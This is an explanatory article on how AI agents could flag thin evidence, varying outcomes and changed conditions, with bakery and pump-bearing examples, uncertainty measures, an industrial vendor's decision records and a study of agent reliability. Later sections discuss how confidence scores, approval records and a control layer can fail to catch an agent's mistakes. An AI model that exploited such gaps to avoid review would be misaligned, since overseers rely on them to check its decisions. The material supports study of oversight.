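# AI agents that flag thin evidence, varying outcomes and changed physical conditions

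## Three limits an agent can report, and the terms needed to discuss them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools or equipment to take actions over several steps, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. For example, an agent can search for flights, compare them and pay for one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers give such systems memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and the systems then pursue goals with much less human help and supervision.

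Some agents decide what to do by searching a store of precedents. A precedent is a record of a past case, including its circumstances, the reasoning, the decision and the outcome. The reasoning is included because a decision alone can mislead. For example, an agent that handles discounts may find that a customer once got one but be unable to tell whether this was standing policy or a single exception. The example comes from Thoughtworks' *context graph* (2026), a consultancy's short assessment of one way to store such records.

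Complete records can mislead too. Suppose an agent sets a bakery's oven by searching the records of earlier batches. A customer orders a three-kilogram rye loaf, and the records hold only two loaves of that size, both good, so the agent repeats their setting. But two good loaves show very little about how reliable the setting is, since one that ruins half of all loaves would produce two good ones a quarter of the time.

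The records contain forty sourdough batches, all made with the same setting, chosen for the same reasons. Twenty-four rose and sixteen came out flat, so an agent that copies the most similar batch may copy a good one or a bad one.

Nearly all of the five hundred past batches of the white loaf were good after thirty-five minutes in the oven. Then a technician replaces the thermostat and the oven runs hotter, so the baking time that worked for those batches now burns the bread.

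The rye loaf is a case of thin evidence, meaning that there are few precedents, or few that closely resemble the present case. The sourdough is a case of varying outcomes, meaning that similar cases, decided on similar reasoning, ended differently. The white loaf is a case of changed conditions, meaning that the physical circumstances fall outside those in which the precedents arose, so the past pattern may not hold. A flag is a statement the agent attaches to one decision, naming a specific limit of the evidence behind it, such as "only two earlier loaves of this size". Van Schalkwyk proposed that an agent should report these three limits in *Context Graphs in Industrial Operations*, with industrial machinery in mind.

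### Lack of knowledge and chance

Statisticians and engineers have long sorted uncertainty into two types. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and more data of the same kind would not reduce it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) traces the words to the Greek for knowledge and the Latin for the rolling of dice. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference by comparing the question of whether a coin will land heads or tails with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word.

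A single probability hides this difference. Compare a coin that the forecaster knows to be fair with a coin about which the forecaster knows nothing, so that every bias from "always tails" to "always heads" seems equally likely. The chance of heads is one half for both. The usual way to separate them uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for an even chance between two outcomes and 0 for certainty:

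$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta[H(Y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome and $\theta$ is the unknown fact, the coin's bias. The aleatoric term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, after learning $\theta$. The epistemic term is the uncertainty that learning $\theta$ would remove, on average. For the fair coin the sum is 1 = 1 + 0. For the unknown coin it is about 1 = 0.72 + 0.28, because even someone who learned the exact bias would usually still be unsure how the coin would land.

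Thin evidence is epistemic in the plainest way. Twenty more rye loaves would show whether the setting works.

Varying outcomes may reflect chance or missing knowledge. Suppose most of the flat sourdough batches used flour from one mill. Once the agent records the mill, the mixed results separate into one group that mostly succeeds and one that mostly fails, so much of the apparent chance was missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show the same thing with two classes of data points that overlap when plotted by one feature and separate when a second is added. They also note that a model with more features needs more data to fit. A baker who splits forty batches by mill, then humidity, then the age of the starter soon has three or four batches in each group, and the problem is now thin evidence instead of varying outcomes. Whether the sourdough's failures count as chance therefore depends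 on what the agent records. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that noise irreducible in one model can become explicable variation in a richer one. If no factor the baker can measure separates the good batches from the flat ones, the practical course is to treat the difference as chance.

Uncertainty from changed conditions is also epistemic, but the record contains no sign of the change. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a small mathematical example that closely matches the thermostat case. All the training data come from one situation, where the outcome is a fair coin flip, independent of a hidden fact $J$. The forecaster must then predict the outcome in a different situation, where it equals $J$, and $J$ is 0 or 1 with even odds. In the bakery, $J$ would be whether the new thermostat runs hot. The forecaster's uncertainty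 is one bit, all of it epistemic. It stays at one bit even after a million old batches, but one loaf from the repaired oven removes it entirely.

Young concludes from this that textbooks treat two kinds of epistemic uncertainty as one. Thin evidence belongs to the first kind, which more data of the same kind removes. Changed conditions belong to the second, which only data from somewhere else removes. In intermediate cases, a few of the incoming records come from the new situation, and the amount of data needed grows in inverse proportion to their share. If one batch in a hundred comes from the repaired oven, the baker needs on the order of a hundred new batches before the record helps much.

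Training several models and measuring how much they disagree is a standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, but it can fail to detect this problem. Young tried it with groups of eight small neural networks on a noisy version of the same case. The true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 throughout, but the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 late in training because all eight had learned the same hedged answer. Young designed the case so that the old data carry no information about the new situation. There is usually some evidence about a real oven, perhaps in a service log or a thermometer reading, but an agent that reads only its past cases does not have it and so has no basis for flagging changed conditions.

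Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that a strict division into two types is a poor fit for agents built on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, though they accept the terms as rough labels and see a use for them in choosing training data. One problem is that the definitions conflict. If a forecaster has narrowed a coin down to "always heads" or "always tails", epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum under the definition that measures how much the remaining explanations disagree, but close to zero under the definition that counts how many remain. The two types are also hard to estimate separately in practice. They cite experiments in which measures of the two types had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the measures were in effect measuring the same thing.

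This objection seems right about attempts to split a model's uncertainty into two numbers. It applies less to the three flags, which refer to things a person can look up: how many similar cases there are, how much their outcomes vary, and what has happened to the equipment. The flags still require judgement, mostly about which cases are similar. An agent that counts every loaf as similar to the rye loaf will find hundreds of precedents and will not flag the evidence as thin.

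### Calibration and discrimination

Many agents report a confidence figure, which can be good in two separate ways. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, about 80% of the cases it gives 80% confidence succeed. Discrimination is how well the confidence figures rank successes above failures. The table below shows ten batches of bread and the chance of success that three imaginary forecasters gave each batch beforehand.

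| Batch | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 2 | good | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | good | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 4 | good | 60% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | spoiled | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 6 | good | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 7 | good | 60% | 40% | 99% |
| 8 | spoiled | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 9 | spoiled | 60% | 40% | 90% |
| 10 | spoiled | 60% | 40% | 90% |

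Forecaster A gives every batch a 60% chance of success, which is the average rate. Six of the ten batches succeed, so A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help a baker with time to inspect four batches choose which four. Forecaster B is also perfectly calibrated, since four of the five batches it marks 80% succeed and two of the five it marks 40% do. The baker can use B's forecasts to choose, and would do well to inspect batches marked 40%. Forecaster C is badly calibrated because it gives 90% to four batches that all spoil, but it ranks every good batch above every spoiled one. A baker who used only C's ranking and inspected the four lowest batches would catch every failure.

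AUROC, a common score for discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, B about 0.71 and C a perfect 1. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the constant forecaster in general terms. Calibration and discrimination also differ in practice. In their survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) report that methods with good overall calibration often struggle to tell right from wrong lines of reasoning on a single question.

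Calibration tests can also miss changed conditions. In Young's case the best available forecast is 50%, and over many such cases the predicted outcome occurs half the time, so the forecast passes every calibration check. But a single observation from the new situation would replace the forecast with a definite answer.

### Why name the limit

Suppose the agent reports that it is 60% sure about each of the three bakery orders. The baker cannot tell from that figure what to do next, because each order calls for a different response.

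For the rye loaf, the baker needs more cases, and can get them by baking a trial loaf or asking another bakery for its records. For the sourdough, more batches of the same kind would only confirm that about four in ten fail. The baker should look for a missing factor, such as the flour or the humidity, and if none turns up, bake extra to allow for the failures. For the white loaf, old records don't help, however many there are. The baker should check the equipment by reading the thermometer and running a test batch, and set the old baking time aside until the result is in. Lin and colleagues match causes to responses in a similar way for software agents. If a request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the user. If a fact is missing, it should search or defer, which means passing the decision to a person or another system. They add that one score cannot by itself identify the right response.

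Sometimes the plain number is better than an explanation in words, or at least no worse. Kirchhof and colleagues grant that a threshold on a calibrated number is simpler to use when the recipient is another automated system. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of the uncertainty may not matter if someone must decide at once. It starts to matter when the person can wait, refuse or gather information. Kirchhof and colleagues also warn that an agent may list the doubts that usually appear in texts about similar problems, whether or not those doubts affected its own answer. Such a flag would look informative but send the baker to inspect an oven that has nothing wrong with it.

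Human oversight is a person's ability to understand, check, override or stop what an AI system does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists it, along with legibility, among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Oversight is hard to provide, and the report's glossary includes acting "with little to no human oversight" in its definition of an agent. A person can check only some of an agent's decisions, and needs to know which ones to check and what to look for. Accurate flags would provide this information, if agents can produce them and people use them.

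## A maintenance agent that reports how many precedents it has

Pieter van Schalkwyk, who proposed the three flags, is the chief executive of XMPro, a company that sells AI software to mines, refineries and other industrial sites. His article describes his company's own product and reports no measurements, but it works through one repair decision with enough detail and figures for a reader to check what the flags would add.

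### Where the idea comes from

In a December 2025 essay, *AI's trillion-dollar opportunity: Context graphs*, Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg argued that business software stores what happened but rarely why. Writing in *Perspectives*, published by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, they proposed storing precedents with the reasoning behind them, which they called decision traces, and linking these into a searchable "context graph". In such a graph, a pump would link to its repairs, and each repair to the person who approved it and their reasons.

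Factories have the same gap. In an earlier article, *Decision Traces for Agentic Operations*, van Schalkwyk points out that a plant's database of readings may show that a controller's target value changed from 340 to 355 at 14:32:07, but not who approved the change or what should trigger its reversal.

The idea is older than the essay. Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years*, a reply from a firm of technology analysts, lists the inventories and incident records that companies have kept for decades. The author worries most that such records go out of date, and that without someone to maintain them "agents learn from stale precedents". Animesh Koratana wrote a follow-up essay with Gupta. *Context Graphs*, from his company, PlayerZero, concedes that these graphs "don't really exist out in the wild today". One reason is that different systems use different names for the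 same thing. In a plant, one pump may have a tag in the sensor database and an unrelated asset number in the repair log. An agent that cannot match the two will miss some precedents and may count others twice.

Van Schalkwyk thinks plants differ from offices because their mistakes are harder to undo. A software company can withdraw a faulty release, but a plant that puts off a repair on an agent's bad advice may lose a $5 million compressor. Koratana had described a cycle in which companies deploy agents and use their traces to improve them. Van Schalkwyk instead wants to start with the record, let operators examine it, and deploy agents once the operators trust it. He calls XMPro's version of this record the DecisionGraph. The agent and its overseers query the same data, which saves a supervisor hours of searching but means that a gap in the record misleads both.

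### The pump bearing

A bearing supports a pump's turning shaft, and a worn one makes the pump vibrate. In van Schalkwyk's example, an agent detects the vibration and recommends replacing the bearing early, and the maintenance supervisor validates its reasoning. The DecisionGraph stores the vibration's pattern, its rate of change and its relation to temperature, along with the circumstances: a planned shutdown ten days away, a spare in stock and a contractor free on Thursday. It also stores the agent's reasoning and the outcome, an inspection finding that the old bearing was three days from failure.

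Six months later a different pump starts to vibrate in a similar way. The agent retrieves the earlier case and estimates a 60% chance that the pump will fail if the plant waits 48 hours, based on how fast similar cases got worse. Then it checks how much evidence supports the estimate. The graph holds 12 similar cases, of which 10 failed within five days and 2 stabilised, so the agent rates its confidence as moderate. It recommends early replacement, and the supervisor can read the reasoning and override it.

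The 60% and the 10 of 12 are compatible if about seven bearings failed in the first two days and three more by the fifth day. Van Schalkwyk gives no count for the 48 hours. The calculations below assume seven, because seven of 12 is 58%, as close to 60% as 12 cases allow.

### How much twelve cases can show

"Moderate" tells a supervisor very little. A range would help more. The Wilson interval, a standard method that works for small counts, gives the range of underlying failure rates that fit the record reasonably well:

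$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of recorded cases that failed, $n$ is the number of cases, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If many plants each computed this interval from their own records, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

| Record | Share that failed | 95% Wilson interval |
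|---|---|---|
| 10 of 12 | 83% | 55% to 95% |
| 1,000 of 1,200 | 83% | 81% to 85% |
| 7 of 12 (stand-in for the 48-hour estimate) | 58% | 32% to 81% |

An agent that reports "83%" for both 10 of 12 and 1,000 of 1,200 hides the whole difference between them.

The width of the interval matters only if it could change the decision. Suppose an immediate stop costs $100,000 and a failed compressor costs $5 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of failure exceeds 2%, so the supervisor can ignore the uncertainty between 32% and 81%. If a small pump's failure costs $60,000 and a stop costs $30,000, the break-even point is 50%. The interval includes that value, so the record does not settle whether to stop, and waiting a few hours for another reading may be better than deciding immediately. An agent that knows both costs should report the break-even point along with the range.

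The calculation treats all 12 bearings as equally good guides to the pump at hand. Suppose three come from the same model of pump under a similar load and get a weight of 1, while nine come from other pumps and get a weight of 0.2. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally relevant cases that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{(3 + 1.8)^2}{3 + 0.36} \approx 6.9$$

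So the 12 precedents count as about seven. The weighted failure rate also depends on which two bearings stabilised. If both are among the nine distant cases, the rate is 92%, with an approximate interval of 54% to 99%. If both are among the three close ones, it is 58%, with an approximate interval of 26% to 85%. The unweighted count is 10 failures out of 12 in either case.

### Choosing which cases count as similar

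The weights of 1 and 0.2 are invented, and a real agent would need a way to set them. Case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that solves new problems by adapting recorded ones, has long dealt with this. In that field, "coverage" means the range of problems that a store of cases can solve. A very large store can still have poor coverage of one pump model.

McConomy, Bond and colleagues tested whether language models match cases better when made to work step by step (*Can LLMs Reason with Case-Based Structure?*, 2026). The models had a library of 87 patterns of AI risk, drawn from past incidents and the research literature, and had to pick those that applied to ten written cases about AI in the property business. In the structured version, a model marked each condition of a candidate pattern as present, partly present or absent, and quoted evidence from the case. The score was the share of an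 expert's five choices that appeared among the model's top ten. The structure raised the score of xAI's Grok from 53% to 83%. OpenAI's GPT-4o did not improve (50% without the structure, 45% with it), and DeepSeek R1 ran out of output space in all 30 of its structured runs.

The expert was also the lead author, who fixed the five choices before seeing any output. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the spread between the three still means a plant could not assume that a matching method that works with one model will work with the next. The step-by-step format also helps with oversight, because a supervisor can dispute "similar load: present" much more easily than a weight of 0.2.

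XMPro's method for ranking past records would bias the count. *The Cognitive Decision Loop* (Van Schalkwyk and Green, 2026) gives a schematic formula that adds up a record's similarity to the present case, its importance and its surprise, then adjusts for age and type. A bearing that wrecked a pump will usually score higher on importance than one that vibrated for a week and settled down. Suppose the store holds 30 equally similar cases, half of which ended in failure. If the agent retrieves the top 12 by this formula, it could easily get ten failures and two recoveries, and report a failure rate of 83% when the true rate is 50%. To estimate a rate, the agent should choose cases by similarity alone and count all of them, including the unremarkable ones.

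### What the flag should contain

With details invented where the article supplies none, the agent's flag for the second pump might read as follows:

> I recommend replacing the bearing within 24 hours. Of 12 similar cases, ten failed within five days (83%, range 55% to 95%), seven of them within 48 hours (58%, range 32% to 81%). Only three of the 12 involved this pump model, and of those, one failed and two stabilised. This pump has also run on a new lubricant since May, which none of the 12 used. I left out five early replacements because nobody knows whether those bearings would have failed. Before the replacement, I suggest repeating the vibration reading in four hours and testing a sample of the lubricant.

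A supervisor who saw only "83%, moderate confidence" would probably order the replacement. Knowing that two of the three closest matches recovered gives the supervisor a reason to take the second reading before ordering it.

### Failures that never happened

The count leaves out the five early replacements because a replaced bearing can no longer fail. Suppose 100 pumps show the warning pattern, and 50 of them would fail if left alone. The crew replaces the 80 bearings that look worst, 48 of which would have failed. Two of the 20 left in place fail. An agent that counts only the bearings left in place would estimate a failure rate of 10% (2 of 20), while one that counts every replacement as a prevented failure would estimate 82% (82 of 100). The true rate is 50%, which neither could calculate from the record.

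This gets worse as the agent recommends replacement more reliably, because people leave fewer bearings running. The number of precedents grows, but the number that show what happens after waiting stays the same. The 12 cases in the example must come from pumps that nobody repaired in time.

Inspecting the removed bearing, as in Van Schalkwyk's example, gives a partial answer. Inspection can show that the metal was cracked, which is good evidence that the bearing was deteriorating. The claim that it was "three days from failure" has weaker support, because it is a forecast that can't be tested once the bearing is out of the pump.

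A plant can also run removed bearings to failure on a test bench, although the load there may differ from the load in the pump. It can record each early replacement as "had not failed by day four" instead of as a success or a failure, which is how medical researchers treat patients who leave a trial. This method assumes that, after accounting for the recorded facts, the reasons for removal are unrelated to the risk of failure. That may well be false if crews replace the worst bearings first. On cheap pumps with a standby unit, the plant could get clean evidence by deciding at random whether to wait, but nobody would agree to do this with the $5 million compressor. Van Schalkwyk and Green add that an agent should take a failure probability from an engineering or statistical model and never make one up from language. That helps if the model is based on physics or bench tests, but a statistical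 model trained on the same repair log will have the same gap.

*Agentic Context Management* (2026) lists the general problem of working out which decision caused which outcome among the open questions for decision records, and notes that even people struggle with it.

### Precedents that copy one another

An agent's past decisions are not independent evidence that its next one is right. Suppose the agent replaces a bearing at a vibration speed of 6 millimetres per second. It cites that case when it replaces a second bearing, and both cases when it replaces a third. After 20 replacements it has 20 precedents, but they all rest on the first judgement. Only the outcomes could confirm that judgement, and replacing bearings early hides how long they would have lasted.

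XMPro's confidence score would rise when an agent repeats a mistake, because the score includes consistency with the agent's earlier decisions. Van Schalkwyk and Green compute it as a weighted sum of that consistency, the quality of the reasoning, the strength of the evidence, the stability of the plan and its fit with the plant's objectives.

A sum can also hide thin evidence. Suppose all five parts have equal weight, and the evidence scores 0.2 while the rest score 0.9. The total is 0.76, so if the plant sends only plans below 0.7 to a person, this one goes ahead. XMPro's *The Cognitive Decision Loop*, a product page with the same name as the paper, describes the company's confidence figure as "computed from the evidence, not asserted by the model". That is better than relying on a language model's own estimate of its confidence, but the agent still needs a separate limit on the evidence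 score. Van Schalkwyk and Green allow this by letting a plant set independent thresholds as well as sums, and they acknowledge that the scores can be badly calibrated.

Outcomes can also depend on one another. If the 12 bearings came in a few shipments, a bad shipment would make several fail together. A standard formula treats $n$ cases as equivalent to $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones when every pair has a correlation of $\rho$. With a modest correlation of 0.3, the 12 bearings are equivalent to about 2.8 independent cases.

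XMPro's *How Do Agents Make Decisions Under Uncertainty?* calls for at least two independent sources before any consequential decision. The company uses separate agents with separate information, and sometimes different underlying models, because it holds that two correlated opinions don't reduce uncertainty. The principle is right, but two agents that consult the same DecisionGraph share its errors. Discussion among several roles did not help either in the experiment by McConomy and colleagues. One role proposed risk patterns, another challenged them and a third wrote the summary, and all three models tested did slightly worse than with no structure. The sceptic kept rejecting sound patterns because the case did not state every condition outright. A single model played all the roles in each run, so the experiment did not test XMPro's design.

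McConomy and colleagues also describe a companion study in which an expert corrected such a system over several rounds. By the second round, the main source of error was that the expert and the system were each overcorrecting in response to the other. The researchers conclude that simply storing every corrected case can make later assessments worse. This finding matters for van Schalkwyk, who wants the DecisionGraph to learn from each human override.

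### Exceptions copied as rules

Van Schalkwyk gives an example of a one-off exception to a plant's rule, which is to call maintenance when vibration exceeds 7.1 millimetres per second. Staff once called at 6.8 because the crew had replaced the bearing under warranty three months before, a similar unit had failed at 6.9 in the previous quarter, and the supervisor approved early work given the production schedule.

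The same record can mislead an agent that copies it. Months later another pump reaches 6.8, with an older bearing, no failed sister unit and a full order book. An agent that matches only on vibration treats the record as a precedent and calls maintenance. After a few such calls, the plant's threshold has in effect moved from 7.1 to 6.8 without anyone deciding to move it. The opposite error is worse. If the staff once let a pump run to 7.6 because a shutdown was due the next morning, an agent could copy the delay when no shutdown is due.

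One remedy is to store an exception's limits with it. Akira AI's *From Systems of Record to Systems of Reasoning*, also a vendor's article, gives the example of a customer who waives a $12,400 penalty because a regional cloud outage caused the supplier's failure. The record includes the dates of the outage, the name of the manager who approved the waiver and a note that it sets no precedent for later outages. This works when somebody thinks to write the note. The condition-by-condition matching that McConomy and colleagues tested would be a backup, because an agent that had to mark "replaced within three months: absent" would see that the 6.8 case does not fit.

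Another approach is to restrict what the agent generalises from. *Decision Context* (2026) compares several ways for agents to reuse their own records. In one, a language model reads past traces and turns recurring failures into rules. When it saw complete traces, it "produces rules about everything", so the designers showed it only the record of tool use, where a repeated failure is easy to observe. This leaves out the conversation around the tool use, and with it most of the reasons that a context graph is meant to keep. The agent receives the rules in every task, under a heading that makes them mandatory, so a mistaken rule applies everywhere. Scores in the comparison ranged from 70% for plain retrieval from a graph of traces to 95% for the most elaborate design, which shows that the way an agent stores and retrieves precedents makes a large difference. A test of flags would also need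 tasks for which the store holds no good precedent, to see whether the agent reports this.

The reasons in the record may also be wrong. *Agentic Context Management* warns that people often write down a justification after the fact, and that most decisions leave no record. XMPro's plant agents log their own reasoning automatically, but the company acknowledges that the most valuable traces are in the heads of experienced operators and "don't exist in any system". An operator may know that a certain noise means six hours to failure, whatever the sensors show. If nobody has recorded that, the agent will count its 12 cases correctly but miss the best evidence.

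### When the plant changes

Van Schalkwyk relies mainly on people to handle changed conditions. Engineers can query the DecisionGraph to see why it links two things, what evidence supports a pattern and whether the pattern has ever led to a bad outcome, and they can correct whatever contradicts physics. But these queries all search past cases, and as Young's example showed, past cases may not show that conditions have changed. The line about lubricant in the flag above therefore depends on a link from the pump to its service log.

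Such links are hard to keep complete. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) tested them on business workflows in which, for example, a late delivery estimate disqualifies a supplier and makes the later approvals and reminders obsolete. One method followed the links in a graph to find and repair the affected decisions, and another recomputed everything from the full context. The results did not support giving up full recomputation in all cases. Repair through links is useful only to the extent that the agent has recorded what each decision was based on.

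XMPro is also developing a way for agents to learn the effects of their actions from measured results. The agent stores an estimated effect $\mu$ and a precision $\beta$, which is higher the surer the estimate. After a measurement $W$ with precision $\beta^W$, it updates both:

$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{\beta\mu + \beta^W W}{\beta + \beta^W}, \qquad \beta \leftarrow \beta + \beta^W$$

Suppose a manual gives 2 points as the yield increase from a cleaning cycle, and the agent starts with that estimate at precision 1. It then measures an increase of only 0.5 points, at precision 4. Its new estimate is 0.8, and more such measurements would bring it close to 0.5, correcting the manual's figure. XMPro notes that the precision only increases, and presents this as a way to track what the agent has learned.

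This is a defect when conditions change. After 100 such measurements, the precision is about 400. If the plant then changes its raw material and the true effect becomes 2, the next measurement moves the estimate only from 0.50 to 0.52. The agent needs about 100 more measurements to get halfway to the new value, and it reports high confidence throughout. The usual fix is to give old measurements less weight as they age, which helps the agent notice changes sooner but reduces the effective number of cases. XMPro describes the mechanism as "in active development rather than shipped", so this could still be fixed.

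### From advice to autonomy

Van Schalkwyk proposes three modes of operation. In advisory mode, the agent recommends and a person approves. In supervised mode, the agent acts within set bounds while a person monitors it. In autonomous mode, it acts alone and people review its decisions periodically. Every mode adds to the DecisionGraph. Van Schalkwyk's goal is to give the agent more autonomy as evidence accumulates that its reasoning works, so that decisions that once needed approval no longer do.

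He does not say how much evidence should justify a step, but the Wilson interval gives a rough idea. If an agent has been right every time in $n$ decisions of one kind, the lower end of the 95% interval is $n/(n + 3.84)$. To support a claim that the agent is right at least 95% of the time, the plant needs 73 successes in a row. For 99% it needs 381. A plant may see enough routine readings to get there in weeks, but the record grows most slowly for rare and expensive decisions, and at the rate of the 12 similar bearing cases it may take decades.

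The successes also have to be real. In advisory mode the graph quickly fills with approvals, and an approval shows only that a supervisor agreed, perhaps after a glance. Each step towards autonomy then reduces the number of overrides, which are the record's best source of disagreement. Changing the language model is also a problem, because the recorded successes came from the old one. Van Schalkwyk and Green count it as an advantage that a plant can swap in a new model and keep the rest of the system, but after the result that McConomy and colleagues found with Grok and GPT-4o, a plant would be wise to return to advisory mode and start a new count.

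XMPro's second barrier between the agent and the machinery is a separate control layer that carries out the agent's decisions and blocks any action outside fixed limits. The agent cannot change these limits by learning. The control layer protects strongly against dangerous commands but much less against mistaken waiting, because an agent that wrongly leaves a bearing in place issues no command to block.

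The published evidence does not yet test whether the flags are accurate. XMPro reports savings of $16 million a year at an oil and gas company and $10 million a year at a potash mine, and more than 15 days of autonomous running at a petrochemical site. These figures concern the business value of its software, and good predictions could produce them with or without accurate flags. The company's product page lists the agents as "proven in production", while XMPro's *Agentic Operations for Industrial Enterprises*, on its development site, describes them as in "active pilots". Van Schalkwyk and Green say they have no benchmark results yet, and they list calibration and overreliance among the topics for future studies.

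Van Schalkwyk and Whiteley (2026) write in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment* that economic pressure, a shortage of workers and geopolitical competition are pushing agents into safety-critical work faster than methods for governing them can mature. That pressure tempts companies to treat a long record as a good one.

While the agent is still in advisory mode, a plant could test the flags cheaply by giving it old cases in which nobody intervened, with the outcomes hidden. The agent would make its estimates and print its flags using only the records that existed at the time. If the flagged estimates are wrong no more often than the unflagged ones, the flags don't help identify unreliable estimates. Twelve bearings are too few for this test, so the plant would have to pool cases from pumps, fans and compressors. The result would show how the flags perform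 on average, but not on any particular machine.

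## The same agent and the same task, with different results

An agent run twice on the same case would often give different advice, though a test on old cases assumes it would give the same advice. A language model builds its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. Developers can set a parameter called temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most likely piece, but small differences remain because computers round their arithmetic and servers process requests in changing batches. One different word early in a task can lead an agent to a different search and then to a different decision.

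When an agent flags varying outcomes in a plant's records, it may have reasoned differently each time, or it may have made the same decision each time and had different luck. An overseer needs to know which, because a fault in the agent and a fault in the seals need different repairs.

### Five runs of every task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University measured how much agents vary. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, run code and read files. In τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service, the agent talks to a simulated customer, changes or refuses to change a booking, and passes if the airline's database ends up in the right state. The team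 used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

The study has twelve measures in four groups. Consistency covers whether repeated runs end the same way, use a similar mix of actions, take them in the same order and cost the same. Robustness covers failing tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability covers calibration, discrimination and the Brier score, which is based on the average squared gap between stated confidence and result. Safety covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm it does when it does so. The overall reliability score averages the first three groups and leaves out safety, because averaging could hide rare but disastrous failures.

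For outcome consistency, each task is scored as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of its five runs that succeeded, and the agent's overall score is the average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, and 0 if the agent passes it half the time. Four successes in five runs give a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. If the agent's true success rate on that task is 80%, it has only about a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row, but a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. A developer who demonstrates only the best of five runs therefore makes the agent look more reliable than it will be for a customer.

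The score distinguishes between agents with the same accuracy. If two agents are each 60% accurate, one that passes the same 60% of tasks every time scores 1, while one that passes each task in three of every five runs scores 0.04. An overseer can learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but can't tell from the task when the second agent's work needs checking.

Scoring agents on only five runs makes them look a little steadier than they are. If the true success rate on a task is $p$, the expected score is $(2p-1)^2 + 4p(1-p)/5$, where the second term is the error from using five runs. An agent with a true rate of 80% on every task would average 0.49 instead of 0.36, and one with a true rate of 50% would average 0.20 instead of 0.

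### Accuracy rose much faster than reliability

Over the 24 months of releases that Rabanser and colleagues covered, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability improved only a little. The GAIA *Benchmark* page on the team's Princeton website lists scores for all 15 agents, and six of them are below in order of accuracy. Calibration here is 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, so 0.97 means a gap of three percentage points.

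| Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.9% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 25.7% | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 62.8% | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

Agents' accuracy on GAIA ranges from 12.9% to 79.2%, but their overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.85. An agent that answered a quarter of the questions correctly scored as high on overall reliability as one that answered three quarters correctly.

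Part of this flatness comes from how the scores are built. An agent that reliably fails scores well on consistency, and an agent with 12.9% accuracy cannot score below 0.55 even if its few successes are spread evenly over all the tasks. A user gains a great deal when consistent failure turns into consistent success, but the consistency score does not reflect that gain. Robustness was already close to its maximum for most models, so it had little room to rise.

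Agents of similar accuracy make a fairer comparison, and their consistency differs widely. The 62.8% row matches the figures for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, on Princeton's *Agent* page. That agent's outcome consistency was 0.60, against 0.84 for the agent with 68.5% accuracy. A task with mixed results over five runs scores either 0.36 or 0.04, so a mean of 0.60 implies that between 42% and 63% of tasks had mixed results. For the other agent, the range is 17% to 25%. Some of the variation may come from the web, since agents working on GAIA tasks visit live pages that can change between runs.

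Reliability improved more on τ-bench, where every run starts from the same database. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page gives that model, released in March 2024, an accuracy of 20.5% and an overall reliability of 0.70. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives 60.3% and 0.81 for that model, released in December 2025, and GPT-5.5 reached 79.5% and 0.89. Most of the reliability gain from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 came from predictability, which rose from 0.38 to 0.84, while consistency rose from 0.74 to 0.84. With only 26 tasks, each task counts for almost four points of accuracy, so small differences between models mean little.
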